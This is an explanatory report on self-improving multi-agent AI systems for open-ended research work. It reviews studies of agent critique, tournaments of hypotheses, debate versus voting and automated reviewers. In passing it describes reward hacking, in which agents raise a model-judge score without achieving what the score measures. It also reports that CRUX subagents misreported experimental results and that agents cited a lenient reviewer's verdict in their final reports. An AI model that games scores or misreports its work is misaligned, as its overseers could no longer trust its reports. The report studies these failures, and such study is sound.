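# Self-improvement of multi-agent AI systems working on open-ended tasks

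## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to improve itself?

A group of AI agents improves itself when it uses its own work and feedback to do better, without a person correcting it at every round. Researchers began building such groups from language models in 2023, and by 2026 they were drafting, criticising and revising scientific hypotheses, proposals and papers. "Better" can refer to the document the group is writing, the way the group works, or the underlying language model, and using one word for all three causes a good deal of confusion.

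The definition of self-improvement in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also allows outside help. The loop only has to run without continuing human annotation or correction, so outside verifiers, critics and teacher models may take part.

### A writer, a reviewer and an editor

Suppose a charity asks three AI agents to write a proposal for a study of whether air filters in primary-school classrooms reduce the number of days children miss because of illness. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops. The model produces text that includes commands, such as searching for papers, opening a file or doing a calculation. A program carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which then takes its next step.

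The writer agent searches the literature and drafts the proposal. The reviewer agent criticizes the draft, noting for example that forty classrooms may be too few to detect a plausible effect and that there is no plan for schools that drop out. The editor agent decides which criticisms the writer must answer and when the proposal is finished. The three form a group, or multi-agent system, because they exchange messages and files while working on one task. They may well be copies of the same model, given different roles. A role is often little more than a page of instructions and a list of the tools the agent may use.

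The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the role instructions, the tools, the memory, and the control code that passes files from one agent to the next. The workflow is the part of the scaffold that determines which agent does what, in what order, and what it passes on. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a model plus a harness, working in some environment. Separating the model from the scaffold is practical because anyone can edit a scaffold in an afternoon, whereas changing the model means training it.

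Google's Co-Scientist is a real counterpart of the charity's three agents. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built on the Gemini model. A Generation agent proposes research hypotheses, a Reflection agent reviews them, a Ranking agent compares them in pairs, and an Evolution agent rewrites them. A Supervisor agent allocates the computing resources.

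A task is open-ended when it has many acceptable results and no answer key or test that settles how good a result is. The charity's proposal is open-ended because two excellent proposals might share no sentence and have different study designs. If the charity had asked for a function that converts dates from one calendar to another, a test suite could settle whether the agents had succeeded by comparing the function's output with the right answers for a few hundred dates. Open-endedness is a matter of degree, and parts of the proposal can be checked too. Reviewers can check whether the budget adds up and the cited papers exist, and a statistician can redo the calculations. But a proposal could pass all of these checks and still address a question that isn't worth the money.

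### What changes: the work, the scaffold or the weights

Suppose the group takes the air-filter proposal through five drafts, and the fifth is much better than the first. Only the proposal has improved. If the charity comes back the next morning for a proposal on school meals, the agents will start with the same model and the same instructions as before. Liu and colleagues classify improvement by what changes, so a revised document, even one that somebody keeps, does not count as lasting improvement of the agent unless the revision also alters something reusable.

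Suppose the editor then adds a line to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to check the sample size against the smallest effect worth finding. That line is part of the scaffold, so it will still be there for the school-meals proposal. A group can also change its scaffold in larger ways, such as storing notes on past failures, adding a second reviewer that reads only the budget, or editing its control code. Some researchers keep archives of agents that rewrite their own code.

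Training can also make a lasting change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. The model is trained on the group's transcripts, or on the drafts that the group's reviewer rated highest, and a somewhat different model then writes the next proposal.

Only changes to the scaffold and the weights can produce lasting improvement, because only they carry over to the next task. But they may also make the group worse. For example, the new line about sample sizes could make the reviewer focus so much on statistics that it misses a badly chosen question. Checking for this requires testing the changed group on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in the loop.

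Papers differ on what counts as self-improvement. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another survey, reserves "self-improving" for systems that make persistent updates to their own components. Yang and colleagues also count refining answers at run time, without changing the model's weights, as one stage of self-improvement. Gottweis and colleagues go further and use "recursive self-improvement" when hypotheses get better during work on a single research goal. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), which describes a system for biological research, has "within-task recursive self-improvement" in its subtitle. Under the stricter definition, both systems are revising a piece of work rather than improving themselves.

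"Recursive" ought to add a further condition: the improved system is also better at improving. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* puts this in one line,

x_(t+1) = Imp_t(x_t),

where x_t is the whole state of the system at step t (model, scaffold, data, training machinery) and Imp_t is the mechanism that diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them and installs the ones it accepts. Imp_t is itself part of x_t. If it stays fixed, the system may go on getting better for a long time, but the survey puts it at level three on a scale of five. Levels four and five require that the system can rewrite Imp_t as well, within a bounded domain at level four and across broad, changing domains at level five. In the charity's group, the mechanism might be the editor's habit of adding one lesson after each job. Recursion would begin if the group replaced that habit with another, such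 as trying each lesson on two old proposals before keeping it, and if the lessons it then collected were more useful than before.

A system that can rewrite its improvement mechanism does not necessarily produce a better one. A fair test gives the old and new mechanisms the same starting system and budget, then compares their results. Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In MetaRSI-v1, a system for automated AI research, the revised mechanism gained 7.2 points in the next period, against 4.9 for the unrevised one. Over five periods it gained 26.2 points against 20.7, though the gain per period shrank for both. In AIDE², which rewrites research agents, the two mechanisms finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to distinguish with three runs each.

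### Internal and external feedback

A group needs feedback to tell whether a change is an improvement. Internal feedback, such as the reviewer's comments, a mark out of ten or the editor's verdict, comes from the group's own agents. External feedback is information from outside the group, such as a program's output, a test suite, a measurement or a human judgement. If the charity's statistician reads the draft and says that the design can't work, that is external feedback, and so is a laboratory result. For example, oncologists picked five drugs for testing from Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and Gottweis and colleagues report that three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the dish.

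The distinction matters because the agents may all be wrong in the same way. If most schools in the region already own air filters, but the writer and the reviewer are copies of one model that was never given this fact, they can discuss the draft at length without either one mentioning it.

Many arrangements fall somewhere between the two. For example, a reviewer agent might run the proposal's analysis code on made-up data. The run is an external check on the code, because it will show a fault even if the reviewer thought the code worked. But the reviewer chose which data to make up and how large an effect to assume, and nothing outside the group checks those choices. Tests that an agent writes for its own program are similarly mixed, because the program is actually run but the agent decides what counts as passing. A reviewer with a search engine can at least find out that somebody has already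 done the study. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent search tools, this stopped hypotheses that looked new but were implausible from getting through.

Researchers classify borderline kinds of feedback differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count criticism from any other model as external. In this report, feedback from a reviewer inside the group counts as internal, whichever model the reviewer runs on, because the distinction depends on whether new information comes from outside the group. Liu and colleagues separate human, environmental and AI feedback, and they caution that a model's marks don't become human feedback just because people wrote the marking scheme.

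### How comparisons become scores

When no test exists for the agents' work, a person or a model has to judge it. Scores out of ten are hard to compare, because a seven for one draft may not mean the same as a seven for another. Judging which of two drafts is better is often easier. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes a group of agents for scientific research, justifies ranking ideas by tournament on the grounds that pairwise comparisons can yield a stable ranking from noisy judgements without calibrated absolute scores.

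The simplest summary of such comparisons is the win rate, the share that a draft wins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public ranking of chatbots, explains the trouble with it: a plain average treats all wins equally, so a draft that met only weak opponents looks as good as one that beat strong ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry, whose names it bears, rediscovered it in 1952. It gives every item i a strength s_i and sets

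P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If the third draft of the air-filter proposal has strength 1.2 and the first draft 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and exp(-0.8) is about 0.45. The judge should then pick the third draft over the first with probability 1/1.45, or about 69% of the time.

In practice, a computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed comparisons most probable. With two drafts, this can be done by hand. If one draft wins 75 comparisons out of 100, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody compared. If draft three beats draft two at 3 to 1, and draft two beats draft one at 3 to 1, the model predicts that draft three will beat draft one at 9 to 1. This prediction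 can fail because a judge might prefer three to two, two to one, and one to three, and giving each draft a single strength cannot reproduce those preferences.

Elo ratings, used in chess, express Bradley-Terry strengths on another scale. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) rates language models by having them set puzzles for one another, using the form P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_B - E_A)/400)). One unit of Bradley-Terry strength is about 174 Elo points, so the gap of 0.8 between the two drafts is about 139 points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and 400 points about 91 per cent.

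Only differences between ratings matter, so the scale needs an arbitrary reference point; Henniger and Poesia set one model at 1,000. A proposal rated 1,500 may therefore be poor but better than the others. Flaws in the judge also affect the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues tracked Co-Scientist across 203 research goals, divided each run into ten equal parts, and found that the Elo ratings of its hypotheses kept rising from the first part to the last. But those ratings came from the system's own tournament, and the researchers note that the metric is not based on independent ground truth. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, says that debate scores, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents "all reduce to one model grading another". A group that tries to raise such a score may succeed without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

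Human judges gave Co-Scientist a more modest result. On 11 of the goals, the experts who had written them ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if they were all ranked equally well. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

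### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The basic loop dates from the spring of 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafted an answer, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat its first attempts 74.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent, because the models could not find their own errors; ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote itself a short lesson after each failed attempt and reread its last few lessons before the next. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator without any change to its weights. The lessons carried over to later attempts, but only at the same task, so Reflexion falls on the border between improving the work and improving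 the scaffold. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), a group of three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.0 to 81.8 per cent in arithmetic and from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent in school mathematics.

Huang and colleagues then removed the outside help by asking models to review their own reasoning without being told whether it was right. Accuracy fell. On school mathematics, GPT-4 went from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after a single round. Some earlier successes, including Reflexion's in question answering, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 per cent in mathematics,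 but a user who already has the correct answers has little need of the model. Debate scored lower than a plain majority vote, at 83.0 per cent against 88.2 with nine responses each. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct, so they spoiled right answers as well as correcting wrong ones.

All of those questions had right answers, and Huang and colleagues allow that models may judge style or appropriateness better than reasoning. Open-ended tasks require judging both. The charity's reviewer could make the air-filter proposal far more pleasant to read without noticing that forty classrooms are too few. The experiments also used models from 2023, and later sections describe what has changed since.

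## Does review by other agents make a piece of work better?

Review by other agents can make a piece of work clearer and remove mistakes that checking can find. The experiments provide much less evidence that it can fix a badly designed study. Whether review helps depends largely on how often it improves a draft, how often it makes one worse, and whether any agent in the group can tell the difference.

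### Repair and damage

Each round of review has four steps. In the charity's group, the writer submits a draft of the air-filter proposal. The reviewer lists its faults, perhaps that forty classrooms are too few and the introduction is too long. The writer revises the draft. Then the editor decides whether the new version replaces the old one.

Skipping the last step and always carrying the revision forward is risky, because a revision can make the work worse. While shortening the introduction, the writer may delete the sentence that explains why the study leaves out schools with new ventilation. Or the reviewer may object to a correct calculation, and the writer may replace it with a wrong one.

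A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose every draft is either sound or flawed, and let q be the share of sound drafts across many proposals. A round of review repairs a flawed draft with probability a and damages a sound one with probability b. After the round, the share of sound drafts is

q' = q(1 - b) + (1 - q)a.

The first term counts the sound drafts that survive the round, and the second counts the flawed drafts that it repairs. The share stops changing when the round repairs as many drafts as it damages, which means (1 - q)a = qb, or q = a/(a + b).

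Suppose each round of review repairs 30 per cent of flawed drafts (a = 0.3) and spoils 10 per cent of sound ones (b = 0.1). A group that starts with 60 per cent sound drafts has 0.54 + 0.12, or 66 per cent, after one round. A group that starts with 85 per cent falls to 0.765 + 0.045, or 81 per cent. Both approach 75 per cent, and each round reduces the remaining distance to 1 - a - b = 0.6 of what it was. The same reviewer therefore helps a weak writer and harms a strong one, who has fewer flawed drafts to repair and more sound ones to spoil.

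Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation in different notation and tested it. They gave eight language models questions from eight standard test sets, then simply asked each question again, for five rounds. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round, and the resulting curve closely matched the measured accuracy. Accuracy converged to the same level even when they set it to different starting values. The equation also fits the pattern that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's mathematics, where accuracy started high and fell by less in the second round than in the first.

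Those questions had right answers, the models are now old, and no separate reviewer took part. In open-ended work, a and b are much harder to measure because someone must first decide which drafts are sound. a and b may also change from round to round, since the easiest flaws tend to be fixed first.

Keeping the better of the two versions changes the result. An editor who always chose correctly would turn down every damaging revision, and the share of sound drafts would climb towards 100 per cent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they gave their models a perfect checker. But suppose the editor is fallible and, when one version is sound and the other flawed, picks the sound one with probability r. A flawed draft then becomes sound with probability ar, and a sound one becomes flawed with probability b(1 - r), so the share settles at

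ar / (ar + b(1 - r)).

If the editor is right 80 per cent of the time (r = 0.8), the limit rises from 75 to 92 per cent. If r is 0.5, the editor does no better than chance, and the limit stays at 75 per cent, but the group takes longer to reach it. If the editor is wrong more often than right, the group does worse than it would without an editor.

| What happens to the revision | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
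|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always replaces the old draft | 60% | 66% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Always replaces the old draft | 85% | 81% | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Editor picks the sound version 80% of the time | 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| Editor picks the sound version 80% of the time | 85% | 87% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Editor always picks the sound version | 60% | 72% | 80% | 93% | 100% |

These figures probably overestimate how well a group would do if its reviewer and editor were copies of one model. If the reviewer objects to a correct calculation because the model misunderstands the statistics, the editor is likely to share the misunderstanding and approve an incorrect revision. The editor would then be least reliable on the revisions that most need checking.

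### How accurate is an AI reviewer?

The best-documented reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that devises machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automated reviewer works. A language model reviews the paper five times under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model then acts as the conference's area chair and combines the five reviews into one decision.

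Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones for 1,000 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2024. The automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that it also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. When NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, one committee's decisions predicted the other's with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent. The automated reviewer also scored 66 per cent on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. An earlier version, which *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes, had a plain accuracy of 70 per cent on 500 papers.

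The reviewer agrees with a conference's decisions about as closely as a second committee would. That is a modest standard, since the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. The comparison is also inexact, as Yamada and colleagues point out, because the reviewer and the committees judged papers from different conferences.

The reviewer's errors matter more to a group that wants to use it as an editor. It rejected only 17 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while the human committee rejected 52 per cent. But it accepted 45 per cent of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the humans, and its rate rose to 52 per cent on the 2025 papers. ICLR had accepted about 35 in every 100 of the older papers. The automated reviewer would accept about 29 of those 35 and about 29 of the other 65, so half of the papers it accepted would be ones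 that ICLR had rejected.

A reviewer may not be equally good at judging whether a paper belongs at a conference and choosing between two versions of it. Still, the figures give little support for the assumption that a group can recognise a sound draft.

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but didn't know which. They gave one paper an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. People had picked the most promising candidates at each stage but had not edited the papers. The researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

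### Revising finished papers

A reviewer that judges work fairly well may still give advice that doesn't improve it. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether criticism improves a paper. They built a system that revises human-written papers and asked other people to compare the revised versions with the originals.

The system first searches for marking criteria to use as its target. One agent proposes a list of criteria, such as originality or clarity, and a second agent scores papers on each of them. A statistical model then uses the scores to predict how many influential citations each paper will have after a year. The first agent changes the criteria, repeats the process, and keeps the list that gives the best predictions. With the strongest language models, the final predictions were wrong by slightly under two citations on average, compared with nearly five for predictions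 from the conference reviewers' own scores.

A rewriting agent then edits a paper over up to 120 rounds. Each round starts from the best-scoring version so far, and the reviewer scores the new version against the chosen criteria. The rewriter may change only the text. It is instructed to leave the findings alone, and the software blocks edits to tables.

The human judges were machine-learning researchers and engineers who had PhDs or were working towards one. Three judges compared each of 364 revised papers with its original, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three preferred the revised paper in 287 pairs (79 per cent), and revised papers received about 74 per cent of all individual votes.

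This is good evidence that agents can improve the writing of a paper, even one that was already fit to submit to a leading conference. The study didn't measure whether the revisions also damaged the content by making it less accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter may have introduced subtle inaccuracies, such as a description of the method that no longer matches what the experimenters did. A judge who prefers the smoother version could easily miss such an error.

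Zhao and colleagues also conclude that their system corrects weak presentation better than weak science. This is almost certainly true, but mainly because the system could not run experiments. Their scores add less support than they might seem to. With one language model, borderline papers gained 3.33 points on the system's own marking scheme and clearly rejected papers gained 2.98. With another, borderline papers gained 2.86 and rejected papers gained 3.34. The rejected papers ended with lower scores largely because they had started with lower scores.

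*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system without this restriction. When a simulated peer reviewer objects to a draft, a Rebuttal agent can run more experiments and add the results to the next draft. The developers tested the system on 49 research problems from prominent papers at ICML, another machine-learning conference. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the system had not used, accepted more of the system's revised papers than of its first drafts. Most of the gain came in the first round of revision.

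The second reviewer makes the result more believable because the system could not tailor its papers to that reviewer's comments. But this reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which another team, discussed later in this section, found to be the most lenient of the tools it tried. Although the system's revisions went deeper than those in APRES, agreement between two AI reviewers is weaker evidence than the blind human votes for APRES.

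### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist revises research hypotheses rather than papers, and it chooses between old and new versions differently. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced the system's publication in *Nature*, describes the system's work in three parts: generating, debating and evolving ideas. The Generation agent starts by searching the literature, and the Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.

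The Ranking agent runs the tournament. In the 2025 version that Gottweis and colleagues describe, every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. The agent compares the leading hypotheses in simulated debates of several turns and names a winner after each debate. Weaker hypotheses get a single quick comparison. A Proximity agent groups similar ideas so that they can be compared with each other and duplicates can be dropped.

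The Evolution agent takes the leading hypotheses and combines them, simplifies them or fills gaps in their reasoning. It never overwrites the originals, and each altered hypothesis enters the tournament as a new competitor, so a bad revision does no harm unless it wins its matches. This applies the rule of keeping the better version to a whole population of drafts, and it depends just as heavily on the judge.

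The Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a proposed drug for a neurological disease. If nine in ten reviews mention that such a drug may not get from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent can make sure every later review covers this problem.

Google DeepMind reports that most of Co-Scientist's computing goes into verifying hypotheses, largely by checking them against the scientific literature and databases. More computing steadily raised the hypotheses' ratings across 203 research goals. Gottweis and colleagues also looked at 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts. With enough computing, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were rated higher than both the answers of several other language models and the experts' own best guesses, and the ratings had not levelled off by the end.

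A rising rating shows that later hypotheses tend to beat earlier ones according to this particular judge. The rating would rise if the hypotheses were becoming more likely to be true, but also if the Ranking agent favoured detailed mechanisms and the Evolution agent kept adding detail. Gottweis and colleagues themselves warn that the ratings may favour features that scientists don't value. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which describes a rival approach, also points out that Co-Scientist searches for whatever scores best with an internal language-model judge, and that laboratory validation takes place outside the system.

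Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against known answers to very hard multiple-choice science questions. The system's higher-rated answers were more often correct, and its top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. The ratings therefore track correctness to some extent, at least when the options are given and one of them is right. The judge has far less information when it rates a hypothesis about an unsolved problem.

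*SplatLab* (2026) shows that an idea can win a tournament of comparisons and still fail when attacked. SplatLab is a group of agents that does research on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. When its developers removed the component that tries to refute the leading ideas, 5 of 16 tournament winners failed attacks that the developers had held back for testing. With that component in place, none of 16 failed, though both samples are small.

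Human experts could bring in knowledge that the tournament lacked. On 11 of the 15 goals, they gave Co-Scientist's hypotheses average ratings of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, the highest of the four systems they compared. Co-Scientist also led narrowly when the same experts ranked the systems, but both the ratings and the rankings are opinions about untested ideas.

Laboratory tests gave stronger evidence because whether a drug inhibits leukaemia cells in a dish doesn't depend on how well the hypothesis did in the debates. But experts also guided the system and helped choose what to test, so the successes were partly theirs. And a handful of experiments can confirm a few hypotheses, but showing that a hypothesis rated 1,600 is generally more likely to be right than one rated 1,400 would require testing hypotheses from across the ranking.

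Few systems have such outside checks built into the loop. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found only nine that complete the whole cycle from idea to test and back. In seven of them, a mechanical check such as a program or simulator decides the outcome. The survey argues that where a debate or an AI reviewer decides it, the validity of the verdict still needs checking.

### The CRUX shadow evaluations

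The most detailed study of repeated review on an open-ended task comes from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests AI agents on long, realistic jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the project's first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store with one avoidable human intervention.

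Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, then set a harder task. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers and write papers fit for NeurIPS. The original papers' authors, who also coauthored the study, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agents work on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their findings. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

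One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it was built for. Each run used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. The main agent could delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credit for the processors that ran its experiments.

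The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers 2 out of 6 ("reject") and 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"), mainly because the data was poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

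The scaffold included a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had instructions to use three outside AI review tools. In fifteen rounds of revision (dozens, according to the paper's introduction), the group's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent working on tables went through ten rounds and got a "weak reject" every time.

The AI reviewer had noticed much of what was wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues found that its final reviews broadly agreed with those of the human experts. One expert and the AI reviewer both objected that the traits studied in the personas paper looked hand-picked. But the reviewer listed such fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as roughly equal. It responded to the central objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

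This made the papers more honest but harder to read. One expert called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and even the AI reviewer objected to a forty-line passage in which the agents argued with imaginary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask for a more readable version. The agents were largely defending themselves against a critic, whereas in APRES they were revising to please a reader.

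The verdicts also gave the agents little help in choosing between drafts because they didn't vary. If the first version and the tenth both get a "weak reject", the agents can't tell from the verdict whether the tenth is better. The study can't establish how good the reviewer was either, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewer was also too generous, since the experts thought the papers were much worse than a weak reject. The Stanford tool was even more generous and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

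A human team might have started again after these reviews, and the agents had time to do so. The tables agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, decided that the detector could not exist and spent the rest of the run defending that conclusion. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent half its budget; a news report on the study, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026), puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents lost track of their instructions over the days. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the strongest review tool, although the researchers had already paid for it.

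A different model or scaffold might have done better. The researchers repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and scaffold Codex. This agent found more realistic data but used up its whole budget in just over two days, and it too produced an unoriginal paper from experiments that were too small. Its AI reviewer also kept rejecting the drafts.

Two research questions are a very small sample, and there are other reasons for caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. Buntz notes that some of the researchers had already publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself. But the researchers' account of what went wrong doesn't rest on the grades alone, since the logs show that the agents repeatedly received serious criticism and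 responded with small changes.

### The flaws that review repairs

Review works best on specific flaws that can be corrected without changing the plan, such as a confusing paragraph or a number that doesn't match an experiment's log. In the CRUX runs, subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the error each time. One of the agents also noticed a mistake in its statistics that had seemed to reverse its main finding.

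Review can also expose a false claim when it leads to a new experiment. After a harsh first review, the personas agent ran stronger tests, and a fair comparison with a rival method later overturned the main claim of its paper. This improved accuracy but left the agent without a result worth publishing, and no reviewer could supply one.

Flaws in the plan itself are the hardest to fix. The charity's reviewer may be right that forty classrooms are too few, but the writer can respond either by redesigning the study and working out a new budget or by adding a sentence admitting that the study may miss a small effect. Adding the sentence is far less work and partly answers the criticism. An editor who checks only whether the writer has responded to every comment will accept it.

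To include such cases in the simple model, suppose that 20 of every 100 proposals rest on a flawed design that the writer will never reconsider, and that the other 80 follow the earlier figures. Without an editor, the share of sound proposals settles at 60 per cent, which is 75 per cent of the 80. Even a perfect editor could raise it only to 80 per cent, because every available version of the remaining proposals has the same flaw.

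To go beyond that, the group needs drafts that aren't based on the flawed one. Co-Scientist can get them from its Generation agent, which keeps proposing new hypotheses while the Evolution agent works on the old ones. The CRUX agents could have given the question to a new subagent without telling it about the failed approaches. They routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely to start again.

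## Does a group do better than one agent with the same computing budget?

Starting again uses computing that a single agent could have used on its own, and so does every round of review. On questions with definite answers, agents that debate usually do no better than agents that answer separately and vote. Groups have done better where the work divides into parts, or where the agents can measure their progress and build on one another's results. Very few comparisons on open-ended work have used matched budgets, and the answer there is still uncertain.

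### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the charity also asks a single agent for an air-filter proposal, and a panel prefers the one by the group of three. The group may have won because its agents helped one another. But it probably also used several times as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, which gave it more chances to produce a good draft. Whoever set it up may also have given its agents better instructions or search tools. A single agent with the same advantages might have written an equally good proposal.

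A fair baseline for a group would be a single agent that can use as many tokens as the whole group, for example by revising its own draft for longer. Another would be several agents that never communicate, with one of their drafts chosen at the end. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes these as the established ways to use extra computing on a problem. In its system, a coordinating model decides when to write a fresh solution and when to build a better one from earlier attempts. This raised accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 4.7 to 18.0 points across three models. But that gain is over a single direct call to the model, so it can't separate the effect of good coordination from that of extra computing.

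Separate attempts are a stronger opponent than they may seem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 - (1 - p)^k.

An agent that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 67 per cent of the time, without any teamwork. This helps only if somebody can judge which attempt succeeded.

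Choosing between two drafts helps even when the judge makes mistakes. In the previous section's invented example, 60 per cent of first drafts were sound, and one round of review raised the share to 68 per cent when the editor picked the sound version 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the charity instead has two agents write separate proposals and lets the same editor choose. Both proposals are sound 36 per cent of the time and exactly one is sound 48 per cent of the time, so the editor ends up with a sound one 74 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8). Two copies of one model will often make the same mistake, which would reduce the gain. Still, a review group that beats a single draft might well do worse than a choice between two drafts.

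Giving a group and a single agent the same computing budget doesn't remove every other difference between them. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic in which coordinating agents found more security vulnerabilities than independent ones, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area that both sets of agents searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

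### Debate against voting

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that debate scored lower than a plain majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and proposed an explanation. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven test sets, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In the debates, each agent read other agents' answers and answered again, for two, three or five rounds, before the agents voted on their final answers. In the voting condition, the agents voted on their first answers.

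| Average accuracy on seven test sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate lost to the vote despite having a larger budget, since a two-round debate takes fifteen answers and the vote takes only five. On medical questions, however, every form of debate among the Qwen agents beat the vote by one or two points, though the vote still won with Llama.

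Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how debate changes beliefs. Each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random. It then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer the group gave. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones. Each agent is right with probability 0.6, so an agent that sees all five answers, including its own, adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average. Its urn then holds an average of nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60 per cent.

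The same thing happens with other numbers. If an urn holds A balls, a share p of them right, and the agent sees n answers that are right with average probability p, the expected share after the round is

(Ap + np)/(A + n) = p.

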